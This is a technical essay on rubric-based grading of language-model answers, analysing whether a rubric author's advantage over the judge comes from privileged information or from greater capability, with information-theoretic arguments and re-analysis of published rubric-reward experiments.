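# Privileged Information and Superior Capability as Sources of a Rubric Author's Advantage

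## Two reasons a rubric author may know better than the judge

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an answer, often with a weight for how much each one counts. Teachers have long used rubrics so that different examiners look for the same things in an essay. Developers of large language models now use them to grade answers that no simple program can check, such as a reply to a patient or a research report. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Han, Yan and colleagues (2026) trace rubrics to educational measurement. They want the criteria to be in plain language, explicitly structured, and split into separate units that a grader can check one at a time with the same result each time.

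The rubric author is the person or model that writes the criteria. The judge is the model that applies them to an answer and returns a score or verdict, and the evaluated model is the one that produced the answer. A common arrangement pairs a strong, expensive author with a cheaper judge, because the author works once per question while the judge has to grade every new answer.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) provides a clear example of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the most capable models available, reads the published files of three Taiwanese national examinations once and extracts each question with its official answer and any marking guidance the examiners printed. Cheaper models then do all the grading. In the main experiment, the rubrics for 24 questions were used for 3,456 grades, or 144 per rubric.

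Training needs far more grading than testing does. Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, sampled 16 answers to each question and graded them on rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria. If the judge takes the criteria one by one, it must give between 112 and 320 verdicts each time a question comes up, and the two training sets hold about 20,000 questions each. They had o3-mini and GPT-4o write the rubrics and used the smaller gpt-4o-mini as the judge. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a second reason to use a small judge that runs on one's own machines. Training with a commercial judge can be repeated exactly only if the provider keeps that version of the model available.

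A rubric saves the judge work when checking an answer is easier than finding it. A judge struggles to evaluate answers to questions it cannot solve. *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, a blog post by cameronrwolfe, lists this weakness among the biases of model judges. A criterion like "the final answer is 9" removes most of that difficulty, because the judge only has to look for a 9. The rubric author has already solved the problem or copied the answer from someone who did.

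### How criteria become a score

The usual score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. In the notation of Liu, Jin and colleagues, in *The Rules of the Game*, a survey of rubrics for language models, a rubric has $k$ criteria with weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$. The judge gives the answer $y$ to question $x$ a mark $c_j(x,y)$ between 0 and 1 on criterion $j$, and the score is

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

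Take a patient with a swollen lymph node in the neck and weeks of fever, night sweats and weight loss. The evaluated model has to name the disease, which is in fact Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025), a paper on medical benchmarks, grades such answers on the diagnosis, the evidence and the treatment, with the real diagnosis written into the first criterion. A small rubric on that pattern, with invented weights, could look like this:

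| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives Hodgkin lymphoma as the diagnosis | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Cites the fever, night sweats and weight loss as evidence | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends a staging scan before treatment | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 8/10 = 0.8 | 3/10 = 0.3 |

Answer B blamed tuberculosis, which can produce the same symptoms. The judge needs almost no medicine to reach these marks.

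Some rubrics include pitfalls, which are things an answer should not do. Giving a pitfall a negative weight can push a score above full marks. With weights of 5, 3 and −2, the denominator is 6, so an answer that meets the first two criteria and avoids the pitfall scores 8/6. Gunjal and colleagues and Xie and colleagues prevent this by rewording the criterion so that an answer meets it by avoiding the pitfall ("does not recommend..."), and then giving it a positive weight. Other pipelines drop the weighted sum. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) pass an answer only if it meets every criterion, so Answer A would fail. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating.

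Designs also differ in what the judge sees. In *RuACT* (2026), the judge sees the question, the final answer and the numbered criteria, but not the reference answer (an answer held to be correct or good before grading starts) or the weights, which the pipeline applies afterwards. Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric and gives it to the judge with the criteria. In *RuACT*, the author's knowledge can reach the judge only through the wording of the criteria.

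### A biopsy result and an official solution

The lymphoma rubric's author could know the diagnosis because a surgeon had removed the node and a pathologist had found the cells that mark Hodgkin lymphoma. Suppose the judge and the evaluated model get only the doctors' notes from before that biopsy. A better doctor reading those notes would estimate the probabilities of the two diseases more accurately and would ask for a biopsy, but would still not know which one the patient had. The first criterion therefore contains a fact that no one, however skilled, could infer from the notes.

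An answer that says "lymphoma or tuberculosis, take a biopsy" is arguably the best anyone could give from the notes, but under a strict reading of the first criterion it gets 0.3, the same as the answer that named tuberculosis outright. *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* is more lenient and gives half marks when the real diagnosis appears among the possibilities but not first. With half marks on the first criterion, the cautious answer would get 0.55.

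*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) provides a real counterpart by turning 304 published cases into step-by-step exercises. One model holds the full case file, including the final diagnosis. The diagnosing model starts from a short abstract and must ask for each finding and order each test, at a price. It can order the biopsy, so a good diagnostician would know to request the missing fact. The judge applies a rubric written by physicians and also reads the case file, so only the diagnosing model lacks the full file.

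The biopsy example also depends on when the notes were written. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, point out that most diagnostic benchmarks take their case text from notes written after the diagnosis, usually the discharge summary. The writer of such a summary may have picked out the symptoms that turned out to matter, so a word like "melena" (black stool, a sign of bleeding in the gut) can reveal the disease even after a filter has removed its name. A strong reader might well "deduce" the biopsy result from such notes.

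Suppose instead that the question asks for the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 13, and that the rubric author has the official solution. By Fermat's little theorem, $7^{12}$ leaves remainder 1. Since $100 = 8 \times 12 + 4$, the answer is the remainder of $7^4 = 2401 = 13 \times 184 + 9$, which is 9. The author can write one criterion for the reduction of the exponent, another for the last division and a third for the final 9. This author also saw something that the judge did not. But the official solution, unlike the biopsy result, is recoverable, because everything in it follows from the question and general knowledge. A better solver could therefore have written the same rubric without seeing it.

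Privileged information is anything that the rubric author saw and that the judge and the evaluated model did not. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (Bablani, Gupta and Chen, 2026) traces the idea to Vapnik and Vashist in 2009, when it referred to what a teacher has during training and a student lacks. A capability advantage is the author's greater skill at the task when author and judge see the same material. An author can have either or both. GPT-5.6 Sol in Lin's pipeline is a very strong solver and also reads the official answers, so a good rubric from it does not by itself show which advantage made it good. The rubric's text doesn't show this either, because the criterion "the final answer is 9" reads the same whether its author copied the 9 or derived it. An auditor has to find out what the author saw and what it could have done without that information.

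The same distinction came up earlier in research on scalable oversight, which asks how a weaker overseer can supervise a more capable system. Many of its experiments use debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) separates tasks in which the debaters have an article that the judge cannot see from tasks in which everyone sees the same material and the gap lies in skill and reasoning. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had used only a hidden text, and acknowledges that this is a limited notion of an expertise gap. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) argues that experiments should not rely on information asymmetry alone, because the long-run gap between people and much stronger systems will probably cover reasoning, creativity and factual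 knowledge all at once. This point also applies to rubrics, although a rubric author, unlike a debater, usually cannot respond to the judge's doubts because the rubric is finished before the judge reads any answers.

### What is correct and what graders accept

The biopsy and the official solution are both information about the answer, meaning what is true or correct for the question. An author may instead have information about the standard, meaning what graders want or accept. The experiment of Asgari and colleagues includes both kinds, fairly cleanly separated. An agent inspects an artificial cloud-computing account and reports its security weaknesses. An inventory lists the account's actual weaknesses, which is information about the answer (the judge reads it too, so it is not privileged here). The author may also see past reports, each labeled pass or fail. Suppose that a report names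 every weakness, recommends no fix and is labeled "pass". The author can then infer that advice on fixing things is optional, which it could not have learned from the inventory.

Skill helps an author less in working out the standard than in working out the answer, because part of any standard is somebody's choice. Whether an assistant should refuse a borderline request depends partly on the operator's policy, and *RubricBench* (2026) describes human-written rubrics that spell out this refusal logic. A capable author can guess the conventions that most people share but cannot derive one company's rules from the question.

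A single rubric often contains both kinds. HealthBench is a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and Bablani and colleagues reproduce part of its rubric for a user with mild ear pain. One criterion calls for the reply to mention causes such as infection, earwax and swimmer's ear, which a medical textbook would list. Another penalises a reply that recommends the user's ear drops without first asking about them. This second criterion is closer to a decision about how a careful reply should go, though most doctors would presumably agree with it.

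The survey by Liu and colleagues sorts methods of writing rubrics by what the author sees, and an audit can start by asking what the author saw. An author that sees only the question has no privileged information, so any advantage over the judge comes from capability. A good answer or supporting evidence gives the author information about the answer. A pair of answers marked with the one people preferred seems to give information about the standard, and it also gives information about the answer if people preferred one because it was right. Sample answers from the model in training show the author what that model tends to do, but the author still has to work out which of them are good.

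### When the reference comes from a model

A reference answer is not always evidence of privileged information. Gunjal and colleagues used reference answers from existing datasets as a stand-in for expert supervision, and they describe the references in one of their comparison methods as the work of "experts or stronger LLMs". If an expert with the patient's file wrote the reference, it may hold facts that no solver could reach. If a stronger model wrote it from the question alone, it holds only what that model could work out, and it is really stored capability. The rubric author that reads it is better informed than it would have been. The pipeline as a whole still knows only as much as its strongest solver, mistakes included. (A stronger model with a search engine or the case file would be a different matter, since it had information of its own.)

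*Rubricon* (2026), a pipeline for writing and refining rubrics, shows how easily the two sources mix. Any available model can write the rubrics, so they can improve whenever a better model comes out, which is a capability advantage. The pipeline also accepts expert answers or reasoning where they exist, which is privileged information. It chooses among five draft rubrics by checking which one best separates a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's, so the chosen rubric also reflects some of the stronger model's skill.

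The two advantages have different limits. Privileged information helps only with the cases it covers. A hospital with biopsy results for 500 patients can use them to grade diagnoses for those patients, however capable the evaluated model becomes, but it has no equivalent information about patients who haven't had a biopsy. An author that relies on superior capability can keep writing rubrics for new mathematics questions, but it loses its advantage when the evaluated model catches up. Switching to a more capable author helps until the evaluated model is itself the best one available.

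The first failure is fairly easy to notice because the reference column is empty. The second can go unnoticed for a long time, because the author still produces a plausible rubric, the judge still applies it, and a correct answer loses marks for contradicting a wrong criterion. Filling the empty column with a strong model's answers turns a pipeline of the first kind into one of the second kind, though its documentation may still call those answers "references".

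## Sorting what the author saw by whether a stronger solver could work it out

A column headed "references" may hold biopsy results or a model's guesses, so an audit starts with a list of everything the rubric author saw, including reference answers, source documents, labels on past answers, hidden tests and any sample answers. If the author is a model, the auditor can find these inputs in the prompt template, because each one needs a slot there. The template in *Rubricon*, for example, has optional slots for an expert's answer, an expert's step-by-step reasoning, a human example answer and example answers from models. If the author is a person, someone has to ask them what they saw.

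The auditor then asks who produced each item, what material they had, and whether a better solver could have derived the item from the question. The first two answers often settle the third, for example when the auditor knows whether the writer of a reference had the patient's file.

### The recoverability test

Let $X$ be the question, $K$ general knowledge and $Z$ the privileged item. General knowledge means whatever a solver could have learned before meeting the question, such as theorems, statutes and published findings. The item is recoverable if $X$ and $K$ together determine it. In the notation of information theory, where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, the condition is

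$$H(Z \mid X, K) = 0.$$

A reference answer that meets this condition is the saved result of work done once. If the entropy is above zero, part of $Z$ came from somewhere else, and even a stronger solver could not work out that part.

The test works better on single facts than on whole documents. An accountant's model answer to a tax question may give the tax due, which a stronger solver could work out from the client's figures and the statute. It may also warn about an unpaid bill that the accountant remembers from last year and the solver has no way to know about. The criteria for the two should therefore have separate entries in the list.

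$K$ also needs a date, because publication turns a drug trial's result from unrecoverable into general knowledge. A model trained on the published paper can then "derive" the result by remembering it. For an audit, it is sensible to fix $K$ at the training data and any search tool the solver actually had.

### What no solver can add

The data-processing inequality is the theorem behind the claim that skill cannot fill the gap. As Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state it, for any function $t$,

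$$I(t(X); Y) \le I(X; Y),$$

where the mutual information $I$ is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an author works only from $X$ and $K$ and writes a rubric $R$. Then $I(R; Z) \le I(X, K; Z)$, so the rubric cannot hold more information about the biopsy result than the notes and the textbooks already did.

Suppose that half of a hospital's patients with the symptoms from the lymphoma case have lymphoma and half have tuberculosis. Suppose too that the best possible reading of the notes sorts the patients into two equal groups, one in which 70% have lymphoma and one in which 30% do. A reader who learns nothing from the notes is right half the time, while the best reader is right 70% of the time. The best reading reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.88 bits, and only the biopsy removes the rest.

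A longer chain of reasoning, a panel of models that vote, a cleaned-up version of the notes and a more expensive author all process the same notes, so none of them can pass 70%. A solver can still guess right about one patient by luck. The inequality also doesn't apply to a solver that can order the biopsy, since that solver gets a new observation.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, apply the same reasoning to judges and then measure it. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system that answers from retrieved passages replied that the passages did not allow an answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

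Kumar and colleagues compared three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On a benchmark of factual claims, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 in balanced accuracy without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Accuracy therefore varied by about 0.02 across the price range, while access to the source raised it by about 0.2. The judges beat chance even without the source, which fits the idea that a judge's own knowledge is a second channel, one that Kumar and colleagues call partial and unreliable. However, the inequality is a poor guide to the size of such effects. Before running the experiments, they committed to 83 testable claims, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met their standard.

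### What the inequality leaves out

None of this explains why an official solution helps a judge with the remainder of $7^{100}$ divided by 13. The question determines the answer, so the solution adds zero bits by the measure above, but a judge that cannot do modular arithmetic still gains a great deal from reading "9". The data-processing inequality concerns what information is present, not how much of it a solver of limited skill can extract.

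Xu and colleagues built a measure for this case. Their own example is an encrypted message with a known public key. Given unlimited computation, anyone could decrypt it, so the encrypted and the plain text carry the same Shannon information about the sender's plans. Any real reader learns far more from the plain text. They therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the observer is able to use:

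$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X).$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the outcome $y$ after seeing $x$, and $\varnothing$ stands for seeing nothing. The first quantity is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the set can reach. The second, the usable information, is how much the input lowers that surprise. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, both reduce to Shannon's versions. With a smaller set, computation can increase usable information, as decrypting the message does.

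Suppose the remainder problem asks for the remainder when $7^n$ is divided by 13, with $n$ drawn at random from a full cycle of 12 exponents, so that each answer from 1 to 12 is equally likely. A judge that cannot do the arithmetic has $\log_2 12 \approx 3.58$ bits of uncertainty, and reading the official answer removes all of it. A strong solver has no uncertainty to begin with, so the official answer gives it no information.

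Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets with the same measure, describes it as making existing information more usable without creating new information. The two descriptions are compatible because Shannon's theorem still holds and only the corresponding inequality for usable information fails.

Usable information also separates the two advantages. Write $H_J$ for the entropy relative to the judge's predictors and $H_A$ for that relative to the author's, and treat general knowledge as built into both. If the author can do everything the judge can, then $H_J \ge H_A \ge H$, and the judge's uncertainty about $Z$ splits into three parts:

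$$H_J(Z \mid X) = \underbrace{(H_J - H_A)}_{\text{the author's skill}} + \underbrace{(H_A - H)}_{\text{skill the author lacks}} + \underbrace{H(Z \mid X)}_{\text{facts from outside}}.$$

For the remainder problem and a strong author, the split is 3.58, 0 and 0. For the hospital and an author who reads the notes perfectly, it is 0.12, 0 and 0.88. These are ideal figures. *Data Checklist* points out that with real neural networks we can't be sure of finding the best predictor in the set, so we train a model and estimate the entropy on held-out data.

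An item that follows from the question but is beyond every existing solver is easy to mistake for one that can't be derived at all. Suppose someone multiplies two very large secret primes and asks for the factors of the product. The question completely determines the answer, but no existing solver can find it. An auditor who saw the strongest available model fail would wrongly conclude that the answer depended on information outside the question. Failure to derive an item is therefore only weak evidence that it is unrecoverable. A checked derivation does show that the item is recoverable, provided the solver hadn't seen it.

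The measure is also an average over examples. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the version of usable information for single examples can be negative, which means that the model would have done better by ignoring the input. A privileged item may therefore help a judge on average but mislead it on a particular question.

### Where real rubrics get their information

Applied to the items that rubric authors commonly see, the test rarely gives a plain yes or no.

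| What the author saw | Who made it, and from what | A better solver could derive | Skill cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's answer or reasoning | A specialist, from the question and sometimes a private file | Steps that follow from the question and the field's knowledge | Facts from the file; the expert's preferences |
| Published paper | A research team, from its own experiments | Requirements that any sound plan must meet | Results of real-world experiments; the team's design choices |
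| Reference solution behind hidden tests | A programmer, from the specification | Behaviour that the specification fixes | Behaviour that it leaves open |
| Planted defect | A person or program that altered a sound original | Errors that clash with the rest of the material or with general knowledge | Altered facts that nothing else can check |
| Human labels on past answers | Graders, from the answers and their own rules | Verdicts that follow from correctness | The graders' rules and tastes |
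| Candidate answers | Models, usually from the question alone | The content, if the models had no other source | Habits of the particular models, which the author can learn by running them |

In *Rubricon*, the expert material given to the rubric author varied across tasks. The author received an expert's step-by-step reasoning for 656 finance and law tasks, a human-written answer for 1,704 HealthBench conversations, and no expert material for the other three benchmarks. A stronger solver could mostly work out legal reasoning from stated facts, and a capable judge can re-derive an official exam answer of the kind Lin used. The HealthBench answers need more caution because they did not score highly under HealthBench's own physician-written rubrics. The pipeline therefore presents each one to the author as a possible answer, "not necessarily a correct or ideal one".

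The same study tested a more direct use of an expert's answer. One model call compared a candidate answer with the expert's and listed the candidate's flaws, and another turned those flaws into criteria. These criteria tended to require details specific to the expert's answer, so a correct answer that took a different approach could lose marks. The final pipeline leaves this step out.

Hidden tests have a similar weakness, though it is harder to see. A programmer typically writes a reference solution, runs it on a set of inputs and stores the outputs as the expected results. Suppose the task is to return the most common word in a text. On "pear fig fig" every correct program returns "fig", and a better programmer can work that out without seeing the reference solution. On "pear fig pear fig" there is a tie. If the reference solution happens to return the earliest word, the stored result is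 "pear", and a program that breaks ties alphabetically fails the test even though the specification never mentioned ties. A rubric author who has read the tests might then write the criterion "returns the earliest word in a tie", which looks like a correctness requirement but only reflects how one programmer wrote the solution.

To create a planted defect, an author inserts an error into a program or report and writes a criterion that rewards a reviewer for finding it. If the change makes a loop read one element past the end of a list, a skilled reviewer can find it unaided, and the author's inside knowledge only saves work. If the change turns a patient's weight from 70 to 80 kilograms in a report that mentions the weight once, no reviewer could detect it. The author's inside knowledge also covers only the planted error. A reviewer who reports a real flaw that was already in the original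 should get credit for it, but a rubric written only from the planted error has no criterion for that.

Human labels provide information about the standard to the extent that they reflect the graders' own rules. Otherwise, a strong author learns nothing new from them.

Candidate answers look like evidence about the question and usually aren't. A model that wrote them from the question alone was itself only processing $X$ and $K$. *Rubricon* shows its author example answers from the stronger of two models, with a warning that they do not represent correct answers. It then uses answers from both models to check the criteria. For a criterion $c$ it computes the difference in pass rates,

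$$e(c) = \text{pass rate among strong-model answers} - \text{pass rate among weak-model answers}.$$

In the experiments, the pipeline used five answers from GPT-5.1 and three from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. A criterion met by four of the five strong answers and one of the three weak ones scores $0.80 - 0.33 = 0.47$. The pipeline deletes criteria that score below −0.10. The only outside information it uses is which model is stronger, and this can be misleading on a single question because a weak model sometimes gives the better answer.

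Another step in *Rubricon* uses no outside facts, so any improvement from it comes from the models' capability. A model writes the worst plausible answer that still meets every criterion. A separate reviewer, which sees only the task and that answer, lists its defects, and the pipeline turns the relevant ones into new criteria.

Seeing candidate answers can still help an author. *Rubricon* compares its pipeline with QSRG, a smaller model trained to write rubrics, and runs QSRG both on the question alone and with added context. It reports the rank correlation between how the generated rubric and an expert's rubric order eight models' answers. With context, the correlation rose from 0.226 to 0.353 on the finance and law tasks and from 0.172 to 0.279 on HealthBench. It also rose from 0.225 to 0.301 on a benchmark of consumer questions, where the context held only model answers and no expert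 material. Model answers may therefore explain some of the gain on the other two as well. On a fourth benchmark, with just 28 tasks, the correlation fell from 0.361 to 0.267, a difference that could easily be noise.

### When the source is a published paper

Papers offer a very large supply of rubrics, and they are the hardest item to sort. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) trains a model to write research plans. Llama-4-Maverick reads the full text of each paper and picks out up to three insights. For each insight, it writes a research goal the insight would serve, 15 rubric items and a reference solution. Claude-4-Sonnet then keeps the ten best items per goal and one goal per paper. The machine-learning part of the training set has 6,872 goals, each from a different accepted conference paper.

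In training, the evaluated model receives only the goal. The judge is a frozen copy of that model from before training, and it also receives the rubric and the reference solution. The judge therefore has no advantage in skill when training begins.

The rubric author seems to have been less skilled than the model it helped to grade. When Llama-4-Maverick wrote plans for the machine-learning goals, it met 10% of the rubric items, averaged over three judges. The untrained Qwen model, which served as both the judge and the starting point for training, met 26%. Writing plans and writing criteria are different tasks, and Claude-4-Sonnet filtered the items, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it is hard to credit the rubrics to greater capability, so their quality must have come mostly from access to the paper.

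The rubrics were still useful. Experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons on 100 machine-learning goals. In a smaller experiment, a model trained with both paper-specific rubrics and general guidelines met 29.7% of the validation items, against 20.9% for a model trained with only the guidelines. This test favours the specific rubrics because the validation items were drawn from papers in the same way. Model judges that compared the plans without seeing the items preferred those from the model trained with both 63.4% of the time.

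One published rubric shows what such an author takes from a paper. The research goal is to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. The plan must revise the documentation automatically, using the models' own experience with the tools. Five of the ten criteria restate the goal, such as that the method be automated, iterative and scalable, and anyone could write those from the question. Others aren't stated in the question but can be worked out, such as the requirement that the method try a diverse range of tool calls. A strong engineer would foresee that the system would otherwise keep testing the same common calls.

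The criterion on stopping is the difficult one to sort. It requires the method to prevent overfitting by deciding when to stop revising "based on the alignment between consecutive documentation versions". A stronger solver could arguably work out the need for a stopping rule, since any careful solver would worry about endless small edits. But nothing in the question singles out comparing consecutive versions, and the team could instead have stopped when the tools' success rate levelled off.

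Goel and colleagues tried to keep such choices out. Their prompts tell the rubric author not to write criteria about minor details of the paper's solution, because several solutions may be valid, and tell the judge to allow different design choices if the plan justifies them. Neither prompt kept the choice out. One plan accepted a revision only if it raised the success rate by more than 5% in a statistically significant test. Gemini-2.5-Pro, acting as judge, marked the plan down because it had no final stopping point, and gave the example of comparing successive versions, "as the reference solution suggests". The objection is partly fair, since the loop would run forever. But the goal also includes keeping the documentation current as the tools change, and a loop that never stops is a reasonable way to do that.

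Publication complicates the test further. A model that had read the paper could recall the team's stopping rule, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that a solver could have worked it out, when the rule was a choice the team made. Goel and colleagues reduce this problem in one of their test sets by using papers from August and September 2025, after the models they studied were released.

Papers contain results as well as choices. A solver without the trial data cannot work out that a drug lowered blood pressure. The result of a machine-learning experiment on public data is closer to the remainder problem, because the code, data and random seed determine it, and a solver with enough computing power could rerun the experiment. Goel and colleagues exclude criteria about results from their rubrics, because someone writing a plan cannot predict them. Results probably still influence the rubrics,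 because teams tend to write up the designs that worked.

Experts also rated the criteria for the machine-learning goals from 1 to 5. A 3 means the criterion is a design choice that a good plan could replace, and a 4 means a good plan would probably need it. The experts gave 84% of the criteria at least a 4. That is good for an automatic method, but it leaves between one and two criteria in a typical rubric of ten that a good plan could fail. The study has no such ratings for its medical goals, where the judges are also harder to check.

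Experts cannot review every item at larger scales. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, by Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, derives rubrics from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents and uses a judge that sees supporting material the trained model never sees. The trained model earned 71.7% of the available reward on held-out rubrics, though a model could earn part of such a score by learning the conventions of the documents. The paper also reports improvement on four outside reasoning benchmarks, including the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH. This is better evidence of real skill, because the answers to those benchmarks do not depend on the rubrics.

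An easier remedy is to rewrite a mixed criterion to ask for the purpose and leave the mechanism open. For the documentation example, it could read "gives a rule for when to stop or reject further revisions, and explains how the rule prevents needless edits". The plan with the 5% threshold and the paper's own method would both have a fair chance of meeting that criterion. It no longer depends on anything only the paper's readers know, so a strong author could have written it from the question.

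## Measuring the two advantages separately

Reading criteria one at a time doesn't settle every case. Two careful auditors could disagree about whether a strong engineer would have thought to compare consecutive versions of the documentation. An experiment avoids this problem by measuring how much the rubrics improve when the author sees the reference, and how much they improve when a more capable author writes them.

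The experiment needs two rubric authors, one clearly weaker than the other. Each writes two sets of rubrics for the same questions, one from the question alone (reference-free rubrics) and one with the reference answer in the prompt. One judge then applies all four sets to the same answers. The judge must not see the reference, because the reference could then affect the scores directly as well as through the rubrics.

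The metric stays fixed too. It can be how often the judge picks the answer that experts prefer, or how well a model performs after training on the judge's scores. It should not come from the reference, because if the metric rewards similarity to the reference, an author that copies the reference wins even when the reference is bad.

### The four cells

Let $M$ be the metric, with one subscript for the author and one for whether the author saw the reference.

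| | Question alone | With the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker author | $M_{W0}$ | $M_{W1}$ |
| Stronger author | $M_{S0}$ | $M_{S1}$ |

The information effect for an author $a$ is the gain from the reference, and the capability effect in condition $z$ is the gain from the better author:

$$\text{Info}_a = M_{a1} - M_{a0}, \qquad \text{Cap}_z = M_{Sz} - M_{Wz}.$$

The interaction is the amount by which one effect changes when the other factor changes:

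$$\text{Int} = \text{Info}_S - \text{Info}_W = \text{Cap}_1 - \text{Cap}_0.$$

A negative interaction means that the reference helps the stronger author less than the weaker one. It also means that the choice of author matters less when both have the reference, because the two subtractions give the same number.

If a team replaces a weak author who has no references with a strong author who has them, it measures only $M_{S1} - M_{W0}$. This difference equals $\text{Cap}_0 + \text{Info}_S$, and the team cannot determine the two terms from their sum alone.

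### What should happen as authors improve

The earlier split of uncertainty into missing skill, $H_A - H$, and outside facts, $H(Z \mid X)$, gives a prediction, because reading the reference removes both. Suppose, to keep things simple, that each bit removed raises the metric by the same amount $\beta$. Then

$$\text{Info}_A = \beta\,(H_A - H) + \beta\, H(Z \mid X).$$

As authors improve, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays constant. If the information is recoverable, the second term is zero, so the gain also shrinks towards zero. If it isn't, the gain levels off at $\beta H(Z \mid X)$.

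These invented numbers illustrate the pattern. The metric is the share of rubrics whose main criterion names the right answer. One set of questions is about modular arithmetic, and the other is about whether each of the hospital's patients has lymphoma or tuberculosis, where the best possible reading of the notes is right 70% of the time.

| Questions | Author | Question alone | With the reference | Information effect |
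|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Weaker | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Arithmetic | Stronger | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Hospital | Weaker | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Hospital | Stronger | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The interaction is −0.50 for the arithmetic case and −0.10 for the hospital case. Both are negative, so the sign doesn't distinguish them. They differ in the level the gain approaches as the author's skill increases, and two authors are too few to show that level. A third author, and preferably a fourth, spread over a wide range of skill, would show whether the gain is still falling.

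If the metric has a ceiling, gains can shrink simply because scores are already close to it, so the experiment should include a set of rubrics known to be very good, to show how much room was left. A strong author may also have seen the reference during training, in which case the gain from being given it disappears because the author already remembers it. The interaction can also be positive, for example when the reference is a long paper and only the stronger author can pick out what matters in it.

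A gain that persists is also ambiguous, because the reference may be like the secret prime factors, which are recoverable in principle but not by any existing solver. It therefore shows only that none of the authors tested could replace the reference. That is enough to decide whether to keep paying for references today, but not to predict what next year's authors will need.

### References and authors in Rubrics as Rewards

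The ablations by Gunjal and colleagues come close to this design. They set aside 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing and drew their training questions from the rest, about 3,500 in one comparison. The trained model was always Qwen2.5-7B and the grader was always gpt-4o-mini; only the source of the training rubrics changed. They scored each trained model on the test conversations using the physicians' own rubrics.

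| Source of the training rubrics | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| o3-mini, with reference | 0.359 |
| Physicians | 0.348 |
| GPT-4o, question alone | 0.342 |
| GPT-4o-mini, question alone | 0.327 |
| Qwen-72B, question alone | 0.327 |
| o3-mini, question alone | 0.324 |
| Qwen-7B, question alone | 0.319 |
| Qwen-32B, question alone | 0.311 |

The information effect for o3-mini is $0.359 - 0.324 = 0.035$. GPT-4o's reference-free rubrics did better than o3-mini's by 0.018. The spread among reference-free authors, from Qwen-32B to GPT-4o, is 0.031. So giving o3-mini the reference helped slightly more than switching from the worst reference-free author to the best one.

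Both effects are small compared with the effect of having a rubric. When gpt-4o-mini rated answers directly with no rubric, the trained model scored 0.239. Rubrics by Qwen-7B, almost certainly a weaker model than the judge, raised that score by 0.080. Much of a rubric's value in this experiment came from making the judge look at specific things, which doesn't require a reference or an author more capable than the judge.

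The fourth cell is missing because Gunjal and colleagues didn't train on GPT-4o rubrics written with references for these questions. The July 2025 version of the paper has a partial substitute from other training data, where both models had references. There, GPT-4o's rubrics gave 0.319 and o3-mini's gave 0.311. Adding that 0.008 difference to o3-mini's 0.359 gives an estimate of about 0.367 for the missing cell. The information effect for GPT-4o would then be 0.025 and the interaction −0.010. A negative interaction is what one would expect if a stronger author can recover part of the references' content without seeing them.

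That estimate is weak because it assumes that a gap measured on one training set holds on another, and because the scores are too noisy to measure an effect of this size. The paper reports two set-ups twice, under nearly the same description. Rubrics that o3-mini wrote with references scored 0.359 in one comparison and 0.372 in another, and those it wrote without references scored 0.320 and 0.324. These pairs suggest a standard deviation of roughly 0.007 for a single result. The standard deviation would then be about 0.010 for the difference between two results and about 0.014 for an interaction, which combines four.

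By that rough measure, the information effect of 0.035 looks real, the gap of 0.018 between GPT-4o and o3-mini is doubtful, and the interaction of −0.010 is indistinguishable from zero. Two pairs are a poor basis for estimating noise, though, and the true noise could easily be double. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper keeps the values of 0.359 for o3-mini rubrics with references, 0.320 for those without, and 0.348 for the physicians' rubrics, so the revision does not change this assessment.

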